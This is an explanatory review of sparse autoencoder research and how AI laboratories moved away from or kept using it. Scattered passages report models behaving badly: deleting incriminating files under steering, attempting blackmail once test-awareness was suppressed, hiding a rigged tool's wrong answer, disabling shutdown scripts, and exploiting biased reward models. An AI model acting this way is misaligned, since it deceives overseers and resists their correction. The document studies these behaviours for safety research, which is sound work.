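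Steering with either kind of direction changed the model's behaviour. Steering away from the contrastive vector for testing led the model to delete incriminating files in a scenario where it otherwise refused. In longer tests, steering with the "fake or suspicious content" latent and with a contrastive vector for fiction each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The audit doesn't show which kind of direction is better, because the team scaled them differently and adjusted the strengths by hand. The team also chose some of the latents because their directions resembled the contrastive vectors.

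In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda credits the result to the contrastive method of subtracting activations for a single pair of prompts. He doesn't mention that the latents also changed the model's behaviour, but he is right that the intervention did not need an autoencoder. Based on his own team's research, he draws much the same distinction as Peng and colleagues, saying that sparse autoencoders are "pretty great" at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but do worse than simple methods once the researcher knows which concept to look for.

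The latents explained little of the ordinary variation between the model's responses. Anthropic collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. Among the rest, the activity of the four latents was only slightly better than chance at predicting which responses were misaligned.

### Exceptions on both sides

The distinction between known and unknown concepts fits most of the evidence, but there are exceptions. Jiang and colleagues successfully used latents for known concepts, searching collections of text for properties that a user had described. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", a search using ordinary embeddings returned a document about repetition, while one using the latents returned a document that repeated itself. Across six collections, the latents generally matched or beat the baselines, and combining them with the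 strongest baseline worked better than either alone. Peng and colleagues acknowledge other exceptions, including good results in steering and in removing concepts from image generators.

Sparse autoencoders had no clear advantage in some discovery tasks, such as the auditing game and the search for faults in datasets. Their usefulness may therefore depend more on whether a cheaper method is available than on whether the concept is known. A probe is usually available for a named concept with labelled examples. A language model can read through a large collection of text to look for unknown patterns, but this is expensive and not always reliable.

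Sparse autoencoders are still used to build and study text classifiers. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses them to find linguistic signs of AI-written text. These signs also make strong classifiers, and people can read what each classifier relies on. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for studying how a text classifier behaves.

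Anthropic has also used latents to monitor its models for known concepts. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training. It used latents associated with deception, distress, awareness of being tested, and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model). In another system card, Anthropic lists monitoring latents among its follow-up investigations of deception by omission. A single dictionary can cover all of these concepts, though linear probes might detect some of them better.

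### What a fair test of discovery would need

Discovery is hard to score because researchers can check whether a reported pattern is real but can't count the patterns a method missed. The best solution so far is to plant something for investigators to find, as Jiang and colleagues did with their artificial texts and the organizers of the auditing game did with a hidden objective. The investigators must not know what to look for, and the patterns should vary in difficulty. A few Croatian texts full of emojis may be easier to find than a slight political bias. Some patterns should also come from text unlike the autoencoder's training data, since Jiang and colleagues found that their latents worked best on data similar to it.

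A fair test also has to count false leads. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for 61,521 latents. If a researcher tested every latent at the usual 5% significance level on two collections with no real differences, about 3,000 would appear to differ. The latents also form about 1.9 billion pairs, so some strong correlations will occur by chance. Researchers therefore need to confirm each hypothesis on new data, using labels that don't come from the latents.

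Finally, every method should get the same data, the same number of guesses and the same budget, which should cover training the autoencoder and the time people spend reading latents. The comparison should include semantic search, a language model that reads the data, and linear probes whose highest-scoring passages someone has examined. A commenter on the DeepMind post still thought sparse autoencoders could be useful for generating hypotheses, but was unsure whether they were better than methods that need no access to a model's activations and no large upfront investment.

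## Which laboratories stepped back, and which carried on?

Google DeepMind made the clearest break with sparse autoencoders, cutting back research on improving them while continuing to train and release them. Anthropic and OpenAI kept using sparse autoencoder latents while developing methods that don't need sparse autoencoders. A retreat could mean that fewer people work on a method, that they expect less from it, or that they use it for different things. There is good evidence that researchers came to expect less from sparse autoencoders and changed how they use them, but little sign that research on them collapsed.

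### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving the autoencoders themselves. They found the results of their own test on harmful requests disheartening, but wrote that these alone would not have changed their direction. They also cited the negative results of Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Farrell and colleagues on unlearning, and Wu and colleagues on steering. Any one of these results could reflect an unlucky choice of task, since nobody knew which tasks suited the method. But the team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the baselines.

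This argument is stronger the more independent the results are. Suppose a breakthrough would lose to the baselines on half of the tasks researchers might pick, and a lesser method would lose on nine in ten. Each independent loss then multiplies the odds against a breakthrough by 1.8, so four multiply them by about 10. However, the tests of probing, steering and harmful requests all used Gemma Scope autoencoders, so a fault in those could explain several losses. Kantamneni and colleagues replicated their core results on a Llama model, which makes that explanation less likely.

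The decision was about how much effort the method deserved. Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment had made sense mainly because sparse autoencoders might transform the rest of interpretability. Once that seemed unlikely, they suspected the field had over-invested. They extended this judgment to transcoders and to crosscoders, which are trained on several layers or models at once. They thought none of these methods was likely to transform interpretability soon, and that perhaps none ever would.

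They kept sparse autoencoders as a tool, particularly for investigating puzzling behaviour, and did not call them useless or tell others to stop working on them. They still saw value in research on the method's limitations and on more efficient training, and said they might return to the method if someone made progress on its main faults. In the meantime, they planned to study how models change during training, models that researchers have deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering.

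In the post on the sparse autoencoder "bubble", agarriga wrote that the team "were stopping work on" sparse autoencoders and starting to work on probes instead. This goes further than the team's own announcement. The post also mentions people who now say that sparse autoencoders don't work, and calls this an overcorrection.

### Gemma Scope 2

On 19 December 2025, nine months after the decision, the same team released a new set of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The release involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. The first Gemma Scope covered only some layers of its largest model, but the new one covers every layer of all five model sizes, from 270 million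 to 27 billion parameters. Its stated purpose was to help other researchers debug unexpected behaviour, audit AI agents and develop safeguards against problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations.

In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post for other researchers, the Google DeepMind team addressed the apparent contradiction of releasing new sparse autoencoders after deprioritizing fundamental research on such tools. The team still hoped the community would find these ones useful.

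The release fits that account, because the team mostly applied existing fixes. It used a version of the Matryoshka loss to reduce absorption, and a penalty on latents that fire too often. For every autoencoder trained on a base model, it also fine-tuned a version for the chat model, much as Smith and colleagues had recommended in March. A release of this kind probably takes more computing than researchers' time, so the team could have produced it while moving people to other projects. But it would have had little reason to train a trillion parameters if it thought the method was worthless.

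### Anthropic's newer methods

Anthropic continued to invest in sparse autoencoders. It used their latents in auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and in monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) described sparse autoencoders as "a valuable tool" and presented a new variant from the company's fellowship programme, the turn-averaged sparse autoencoder. But two of the company's main interpretability papers that year introduced methods that do not use sparse autoencoders.

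Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the autoencoder but replaced the latents with text. Kantamneni, who had led the comparison of probes on 113 datasets, was by then at Anthropic. The method uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer *V*, receives an activation *x* and writes a short description *s*. The second, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average of

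$$\lVert x - R(s) \rVert_2^2, \qquad s \sim V(x)$$

A description can combine any concepts language can express, because the method has no dictionary or sparsity penalty. In the versions the team tested, the reconstructions explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

As with sparse autoencoders, the loss does not require the result to be meaningful. Some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. The descriptions stayed readable, but they often contain false claims about the text the model was reading, so the researchers rely more on themes that recur across several tokens than on specific details.

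This work still used sparse autoencoders as a check and as a baseline. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 called a rigged tool that returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. A circuit traced with latents supported this, since latents for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem.

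Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used sparse autoencoders as a baseline for natural-language autoencoders. They gave an AI agent different sets of tools and asked it to investigate a model from Marks's auditing game that researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers. With natural-language autoencoders, the agent could identify this objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent, whichever set of tools it had. They had latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits.

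This comparison favoured the new method because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation and inherited that model's information about the biases, whereas the sparse autoencoder was trained only on activations from general text. An earlier study had found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model. The result therefore shows how much a sparse autoencoder depends on its training text, which matters to an auditor who doesn't know what text to use.

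Convenience was another reason for the change. Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that sparse autoencoders and traced circuits had taught it "a great deal" but "don't speak for themselves". Someone still has to work out what each latent means.

### A dictionary without an autoencoder

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the Jacobian lens, looks for what a model is in a position to say, even if it doesn't say it. They measure how a small change in the activation at token *t* would change the model's final-layer activation at that token and later ones, then average over 1,000 prompts:

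$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{\mathrm{final}}_{t'}}{\partial x_t}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

The model uses a matrix to turn its final activation into scores for possible next tokens. Multiplying *J* by this matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Adding the direction for "fake", for example, makes the model more likely on average to say "fake" at some point. The directions come from the model's own computation, so there is no dictionary to train, and each direction is already labelled with its token.

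This method produces a dictionary with more directions than dimensions, without using a sparse autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues also describe an activation as a sum of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. They solve for the weights separately for each activation, as in the sparse coding of the 1990s. They kept the idea of a sparse code but dropped the learned dictionary and the trained encoder. They also gave up completeness, as these sums never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what random directions could, and the basic method misses concepts that take more than one token to name.

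Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoder latents to check their results. The lens could describe the directions of only a small fraction of the latents. The model's next layer amplified these latents more than the others and, at some layers, more than the lens's own directions. The researchers suggest that such latents may be closer to what the model uses, since they are not limited to single tokens. This is modest evidence that a sparse autoencoder can find structure that the lens, which takes less compute, only approximates.

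Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens for a task that had been done with latents in 2025. They placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario in which it could blackmail an executive, and removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model then said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

### OpenAI and Sharkey's group

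OpenAI used latents for discovery in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as incorrect advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers compared latents before and after fine-tuning and found one, associated with toxic characters, that strongly affected this behaviour. Steering towards this latent made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it reduced the problem in fine-tuned models.

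Later that year, a team led by Gao, who had also led the work on GPT-4's autoencoders, took a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. They thus made the model itself easier to interpret, rather than decomposing its activations afterwards. But the method requires training a new model, so it can't directly explain an existing one. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team acknowledged progress on such models but saw no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

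According to agarriga, Lee Sharkey's group abandoned sparse autoencoders because of its views on how models represent concepts, and turned to decomposing a model's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey had been one of the Conjecture researchers who first tested sparse autoencoders in 2022.

### Publications after March 2025

Research on sparse autoencoders remained active in 2026. An October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies of sparse autoencoders in language processing. Of the first 46 works in its alphabetical bibliography, 6 date from 2023 or 2024, 16 from 2025 and 24 from 2026. Two of the 46 appeared as preprints in September 2026, a year and a half after DeepMind's decision.

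These figures are only a rough indication, because surveys tend to over-represent recent work, not every reference is about sparse autoencoders, and publication dates lag behind the research. Gao and colleagues' 2024 paper on GPT-4, for example, counts as 2025 because it appeared at a conference that year. Still, if most researchers had left the field in the spring of 2025, 2026 should not be the most common publication year. The count doesn't show whether experienced researchers at large companies left while students and academic groups took their place.

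Some of these papers continue the fundamental research that DeepMind had set aside. They present autoencoders that group latents to represent features with several dimensions, and others that use the order of the text to learn latents that persist across tokens. Many other papers apply sparse autoencoders to practical problems, such as finding documents, detecting false statements in a model's answers or locating hidden triggers that change its behaviour.

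### Lower ambitions

The largest retreat was from the hope of decomposing networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team wrote that they had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on practical safety problems. Near-complete reverse-engineering still seemed far out of reach to them, partly because the reconstruction error of learned dictionaries showed no sign of disappearing, and partly because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one. They could not rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time, but now regarded it as one bet among several. They still considered sparse autoencoders a powerful tool for discovery.

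Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a similarly limited role for sparse autoencoders. For a known property, they advise starting with a well-tuned probe, and for steering, testing directions taken straight from activations before training an autoencoder. They think an autoencoder makes more sense when researchers can reuse its latents across many questions, or when it has a demonstrated advantage in efficiency or precision.

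The original ambition still has supporters. Sparse autoencoders didn't help agarriga's research, but agarriga considers them the best attempt so far to break down a model's concepts, and thinks nobody can fully understand a model without finding those concepts. In a post, agarriga therefore calls for more engineering, such as letting earlier tokens influence which latents fire, and suggests that autoencoders may start to work once researchers better understand how models represent concepts.

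## Would starting from theory have avoided these failures?

Some basic theory would probably have exposed several of the faults earlier, most clearly absorption. But researchers could not have started from a full theory of features, because none existed, and there is still no accepted one. The theorems published since 2024 help explain when sparse autoencoders fail, but so far they have brought only modest gains on real models.

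### What the theory-first view predicts

Under the modest version of the theory-first view, researchers should have worked out which dictionaries the loss favours before they trained autoencoders at scale. Under the demanding version, they should also have defined what a feature is and established when a method can recover one.

If starting from theory would have avoided these failures, the main faults should follow from assumptions that researchers already held in 2023. Later theory should also lead to autoencoders that work better on real models, and methods built on a clear definition should avoid the old faults. The view loses support if the faults came from facts about language models that only experiments could reveal, if the theorems need conditions that real models don't meet, or if researchers had the relevant theory and made the mistake anyway.

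### No definition and an imperfect goal

Researchers had already set out much of the case for theory before Google DeepMind's team changed direction in March 2025. That January, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that researchers still lacked a satisfying formal definition of a feature, although finding features is the central aim of sparse autoencoders. Their co-authors included researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so this was partly self-criticism.

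Failures are hard to diagnose without a definition. Sharkey and colleagues observe that, more often than not, a dictionary has no small set of latents for the concept a researcher needs. The model may not use that concept, the training text may have been too narrow, or the dictionary may be too small. Researchers had no agreed test to distinguish these explanations, which call for different responses. The DeepMind team faced the same uncertainty when its latents failed to detect harmful requests.

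The training goal, sparsity, was also a substitute. Researchers wanted parts that people could understand and that matched the model's own. Sharkey and colleagues argue that splitting, absorption and combined latents such as "blue square" suggest that sparsity becomes a poor guide when training optimises it strongly enough. They mention minimum description length as a possible replacement, which favours whichever dictionary and codes take the least information to write down, but add that no substitute may be good enough. Bricken and colleagues tried to use total information in 2023 without success, which supports that doubt.

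The reconstruction error is another reason to question the assumptions. In work described in the review, Makelov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 Small's activations with reconstructions. The model's performance fell by 10% with an autoencoder trained on data from the task under study, and by 40% with one trained on the full range of text. Engels and colleagues found that a linear function of the original activation could predict much of the error. Random noise could not be predicted this way, so the autoencoders were missing something systematic. Activations may not be sparse sums of directions, or the autoencoders may have needed better training.

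Researchers repaired sparse autoencoders one fault at a time. Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders corrected shrinkage but not absorption, and Matryoshka autoencoders reduced absorption but brought back hedging. A theory of what the dictionary should contain might have let researchers address these faults together, or at least predict that fixing one would worsen another.

### A field in crisis

*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) describes the situation using terms from Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science. In Kuhn's account, a mature field works within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards. As researchers use the paradigm to solve puzzles, they encounter anomalies, which are results it cannot explain. When enough anomalies build up, the field enters a crisis and researchers start to question its basic assumptions. The crisis ends when most researchers accept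 a new paradigm that explains the anomalies better.

Sharkey argues that mechanistic interpretability inherited its paradigm from neuroscience, and that it has passed through two smaller paradigms, or "waves". The first ran from about 2012 to 2021 and concentrated on individual neurons. It ran into trouble with neurons that have several meanings. The second began in 2022 with the toy models of superposition and soon adopted sparse autoencoders. By June 2025, Sharkey thought that it too had entered a crisis. He listed these anomalies:

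- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature.
- There is no general way to identify features with several dimensions, or to tell where one ends and another begins.
- The paradigm does not explain why features have particular positions relative to one another.
- Small dictionaries miss features, and the latents of large ones break down into further parts.
- Latents split and absorb one another, which suggests that sparsity is the wrong goal.
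- It is unclear what it means for a representation to extend over several layers or attention heads, and the partial solutions contradict one another.
- Results on practical tasks are mixed.

Most of these problems are conceptual, as someone who favors starting from theory would expect. But according to Sharkey, the final straw was the practical failure that the DeepMind team reported. Researchers had known about several of the conceptual problems for a year or more without losing confidence in the method.

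The Kuhnian account also only weakly supports the view that the field started badly. For Kuhn, researchers find anomalies by working within a paradigm, so a crisis is a normal stage in a science. Sharkey calls his post vague and subjective, and says the second wave was still producing good work.

An earlier episode in Sharkey's history is a better test. Researchers noticed artificial neurons with several meanings in 2016, and Chris Olah emphasized the problem in 2018. Neuroscientists had been describing such neurons in brains, under the name "mixed selectivity", perhaps since 1998. The idea that a network might store more features than it has neurons goes back perhaps to Olshausen and Field in 1997. Interpretability researchers could therefore have started from existing theory, but they did not. When a commenter asked what difference this made in practice, Sharkey replied that more familiarity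 with neuroscience might have saved the field some time, but not a huge amount. He favours more work on foundations, so his low estimate deserves some weight.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, raised a more basic objection. A sparse autoencoder is trained only on the activations at one layer. It can find features of the activations, which are patterns in how those numbers vary. But researchers want features of the model, which are the units that later layers use, and nothing in the training ensures that the two are the same.

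One of their examples is a layer of ten neurons that takes in a number *x* and has to output an approximation of *x*². If *a* is the vector of the ten neuron values, the output is

$$y = w \cdot a$$

so the model uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space, *w*. As *x* changes, *a* moves through several dimensions, and an autoencoder will learn directions that describe this movement. None of them is likely to be *w*, because *w* is stored in the next set of weights and leaves no mark on *a*.

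The necessary information does exist elsewhere. A commenter found that the gradient reveals it. If *L* is the model's loss, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \frac{dL}{dy}\, w$$

which always lies along *w*. This suggests training dictionaries on gradients as well as activations. But another participant in the discussion had found quantities of this kind brittle and painful to train on.

In a second example, sparsity can favour either separate or combined latents, depending on how many properties are active. Suppose a model represents two sets of properties, such as colours and shapes, with *k* properties from each set active at once. This takes 2*k* active latents if each property has its own latent, and *k*² if each pair has one. Pairs are sparser when *k* is 1, with one active latent instead of two, but separate latents are sparser when *k* is 3, with six instead of nine. Which description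 the model uses depends on what later layers do with the activation, and an autoencoder trained on one layer has no access to that.

Several commenters thought that the title went too far. One pointed out that steering can test whether a model uses a direction. Another argued that a latent for red squares is still valuable because it shows that the model represents red and square, even if the model handles the two separately. Chughtai and Bushnaq's side replied that the same defence would apply to raw neurons, which contain all of this information without any error. On this view, the entire job is to work out the model's own units from its later computations. They also conceded that their argument was not conclusive, which is why the title has "may be" in it.

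Heap and colleagues found readable latents in random networks. Those latents must have reflected structure in the text, which supports part of the argument.

### Faults predicted and faults observed

Comparing dates gives a rough test of whether theory could have warned researchers. Some of the earliest warnings came from outside interpretability. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) trace the problem of underestimated latent values to Tibshirani's work in 1996. They also cite theorems from 2010 and 2012 that guarantee recovery of a dictionary only under special conditions, which implies that recovery can fail without them. For features with several dimensions, Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence from Yedidia in 2023, a year before the circular features for weekdays and months were reported.

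| Fault | First predicted, on paper or in a toy model | First reported in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent values too low | 1996 | 2024 |
| Different dictionaries from the same data | By 2012, in general form | 2025 |
| Features missing from small dictionaries | 2022 | 2024 |
| Latents that reflect the text more than the model | 2023, as a possibility to check | 2023 |
| Encoder that misses the best code | 2024 | 2024, with unclear effects |
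| Combined latents | 2024 | 2025 |
| Features with several dimensions | None identified | 2023 |
| Feature splitting | None identified | 2023 |
| Feature absorption | None identified | 2024 |
| Feature hedging | None identified | 2025 |

For splitting, absorption and features with several dimensions, both Sharkey's list and the *Open Problems* review cite work that reported the problem rather than work that predicted it. Chanin and colleagues explained absorption in the paper that reported it, and did the same for hedging. An earlier warning may exist, but if so it had little influence.

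The first row counts against the theory-first view, because knowing the theory did not prevent the problem. Statisticians had known for almost thirty years that this kind of penalty makes estimates too small, and researchers used it anyway. They fixed the problem within about a year of the first large results, and it did little lasting harm.

Absorption is better evidence for the view, at least in its modest version. Like hedging and combined latents, it can be derived from the loss with a short calculation, and the paired features that cause it are common in language, such as "poodle" and "dog", where the first implies the second. These calculations look easier now than they would have in 2023, because someone first had to think of the right pair of features. Still, a few weeks of work on toy data with related features would probably have revealed all three failures, using a tiny fraction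 of the compute needed to train a dictionary on GPT-4.

By contrast, researchers found some limits of sparse autoencoders by using them. No calculation about the loss could have revealed the weekday circles, which Engels and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders. Leask and colleagues also needed trained dictionaries to learn that large ones partly recombine the contents of small ones.

The episode is also a poor example of a method without a theory. Sharkey credits Elhage and colleagues' work on superposition with starting the search for a practical solution. Someone who started from the best theory available in 2022 might therefore have arrived at the same method. But that theory left open what should count as a single feature, and most of the later problems concerned that question.

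### Recovery guarantees

Chen and colleagues made the most direct attempt to supply the missing theory. They believe theirs is the first training algorithm for sparse autoencoders with a proof that it recovers the true features. The practical version, Group Bias Adaptation, controls how often each latent fires across all tokens, whereas other designs control how many latents fire on each token. It divides the latents into groups and gives each group a target frequency, for example from 10% of tokens for the first group to 0.1% for the last. During training, it lowers the offset of any latent that fires more often than its target and raises the offset of any latent that almost never fires. Common and rare features can then go to different groups.

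The data have to meet several conditions. Only a few features can be active on each example, and they must have non-negative strengths that are not too small on average. Their directions have to be nearly perpendicular. Finally, features must rarely occur together. Chen and colleagues measure this by the largest value, over all pairs of features *i* and *j*, of

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of examples with both } i \text{ and } j}{\text{number of examples with } i}$$

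With *N* features, co-occurrence has to be far below 1/√*N*. In an experiment with 256 artificial features in 48 dimensions, the limit was 1/16, or about 0.06, and recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached it.

This condition excludes the cases that cause the most trouble. Every "short" is a word that starts with S, so the value for that pair is 1, the highest possible. Any general property and its special cases will violate the condition in the same way. The condition is also very strict at realistic sizes. For a model with a million features, the limit would be 0.001. A feature that appeared on 1% of tokens would exceed it even if it occurred independently of everything else, because it would appear in 1% of any other feature's examples.

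The proof is also limited to a simpler algorithm than the one Chen and colleagues recommend. This algorithm has one group of latents instead of several and keeps the offsets fixed. The proof also assumes that the features point in random directions.

Results on artificial data show how much depends on the assumptions. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, Group Bias Adaptation recovered 100% of 128 known features when its target frequencies covered the range at which the features occurred, but 3.9%, or about five features, when the targets did not match that range. A feature counted as recovered if its similarity to some latent was at least 0.9. Nobody knows how often the true features occur in a language model, so nobody can be sure which result to expect there.

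Chen and colleagues also trained autoencoders with about 66,000 latents on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. Their method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK at the same sparsity, without searching for a good setting. It was more consistent than TopK across three random seeds, but autoencoders with the ordinary penalty on latent values were even more consistent in three of four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the most strongly active or most selective latents, about 200 in the larger samples and 33 in the smaller ones. The experiments did not test whether the latents were better for steering, classification or discovery.

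### The geometry that each design assumes

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) asked what each autoencoder design assumes about how a model arranges its concepts. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders work best when a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK autoencoders assume that concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions.

The reason is how each encoder selects latents. Suppose two concepts lie along the same direction, one at distance 1 from the origin and the other at distance 2. If we ignore the offsets, doubling an activation doubles every dot product, so the ranking of the latents stays the same and TopK selects the same ones for both concepts. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1.5 fires only on the second. But if one concept sits in the middle of a ring formed by others, no flat boundary can isolate it, so a single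 JumpReLU latent fails too. TopK also gives every token the same number of latents, *k*, whether its concepts span one dimension or five.

No design is therefore best for every model. Hindupur and colleagues tested this by measuring how badly a design does when the concepts don't fit its assumptions. To pick the right autoencoder, researchers need to know how the model arranges its concepts, but they had hoped to learn that from the autoencoder. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe the same difficulty as a chicken-and-egg situation.

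*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) extends the analysis to concepts that form curves or surfaces, such as the circle of weekdays. A standard autoencoder treats concepts as directions and can capture a circle only with a fixed group of latents that span its plane. The alternative treats dictionary entries as points along the curve and rebuilds each activation as a weighted average of nearby points. The points can preserve the circle's shape, whereas a group of directions shows only which plane the circle lies in.

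Other theory has been applied to real models in a different way. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Sun and colleagues that narrows the amortisation gap. Its developers tested it on Gemma 2 2B against a reference that refines each code over 200 steps. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that coming closer to the best sparse code doesn't establish that the code contains the right features. They also conclude that recovery theorems in general do not automatically carry over to language models.

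The clearest improvement on a real model came from a theory of one fault, absorption. Chanin and colleagues' explanation showed that fixing it required changing the loss, as Matryoshka autoencoders do. This again favours the modest version of the theory-first view, because researchers did not need to define what a feature is. But the improvement did not close the gap with linear probes.

### Parameter decomposition

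Sharkey and his collaborators have proposed a more thorough change, called parameter decomposition. It breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations. If θ is the vector of all the model's parameters, the aim is to write it as a sum of components:

$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

There are infinitely many ways to split a model's parameters into components, so the method looks for components that meet three requirements. They must add up to the original parameters, as few of them as possible should be needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on any one input, and each should involve as little computation as possible. Sharkey calls such components the model's mechanisms. For example, if one component stores the knowledge that the sky is blue, a researcher should be able to delete it without changing the output on text unrelated to the sky.

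This also defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. A circle of weekdays would count as one feature if a single mechanism works on the whole circle, and as seven if each day has its own mechanism.

The requirement that components add up to the original weights limits how finely they can divide things. Suppose an activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Then

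$$x_{\text{blue square}} = x_{\text{red square}} + x_{\text{blue circle}} - x_{\text{red circle}}$$

If a component acts linearly on activations and gives zero for the three objects on the right, it must also give zero for the blue square, so no linear component can respond only to blue squares. A sparse autoencoder latent can, because the encoder can add the evidence for "blue" and "square" and subtract an offset, so that the latent fires only when both are present. This is a simple case of Sharkey's argument that parameter decomposition should avoid splitting and absorption, but it covers only one linear step, and a real model has many nonlinear ones.

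Sharkey stresses that these advantages exist "in theory". In June 2025, he wrote that his team was making progress, but that the methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show convincingly that they resolve the anomalies in practice. Sparse autoencoders also looked promising at a similar stage, when researchers had tried them only on toy data and very small models, and most of their faults appeared later.

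Adam Shai, commenting on the post, questioned whether parameter decomposition was really different. He rewrote Sharkey's description with "activation" in place of "parameter", and defined mechanisms as circuits of decomposed activations. Most of the argument read just as well. Sharkey answered that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that it would naturally resemble the earlier approach because it was designed to solve that approach's anomalies. He expected it to make ideas such as "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

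The definition may also have weaknesses that haven't appeared yet. To find mechanisms, researchers have to measure how few and how simple the components are, and then train on those measures. Sparsity was also such a measure, and its weaknesses appeared only under heavy optimization. A commenter on Chughtai and Bushnaq's post raised another problem for any method that starts from weights. Researchers could know everything about the weights of a classifier that separates A from B and still have no idea whether it is safe, unless they also knew what A and B were. To find that out, they would still have to study how the model responds to real inputs.

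## Was earlier practical testing the missing ingredient?

Earlier practical tests would probably have saved the field some time, though perhaps months rather than years. Several of the first tests favoured sparse autoencoders, and the results reversed only when researchers used stronger baselines. A failed test is also hard to interpret unless researchers have some reason to think a good autoencoder would have passed.

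### What DeepMind regretted

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it thought it had made significant tactical errors in its work on sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. The team had measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and believed it would have moved much faster by testing autoencoders on tasks.

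The team had taken up the method to find out whether it could make any activation readable, but felt it had learned little about this either way in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared in October 2023. Researchers had applied the method to much larger models without it failing, and new designs had lowered the reconstruction error. But nobody knew how low the error had to be, or how to predict from a lower error what an autoencoder could do.

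The team's plans at the time fit this account. In an April 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind gave its two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. Neither goal was to compare the method with simpler ones on a practical task. The team later made that comparison in its test on harmful requests, and it doubts that it could have confidently decided to cut back without such results.

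### Proxy tasks and simple methods

The team now recommends choosing a proxy task, an objective task that gives feedback on progress towards a larger goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they recognize a test, the proxy task could be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. A task is suitable only if success on it would convince the researchers they were closer to the goal. The team could not name a goal for which reconstruction error was a good proxy.

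Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that recognizes only open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. The team therefore advises researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving the goal.

Researchers may still explore without a task, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks and looking for a task that confirms what they found. In one project the team supervised, researchers studying hallucinations with sparse autoencoders came across latents that seemed to track whether the model had learned any facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers where it would otherwise have said "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to simple questions. Anyone can check these changes in the model's answers without trusting the labels on the latents.

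The team also advocates what it calls method minimalism, which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and building something new only when these fail. The team followed this advice when it studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The model was solving a series of mathematics problems on a computer and had learned that it would be shut down before it finished.

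The team read the model's reasoning and found, without needing to examine its activations, that the model was confused because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. But the research group Palisade later found that some Codex models, which specialize in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation did not cover every model.

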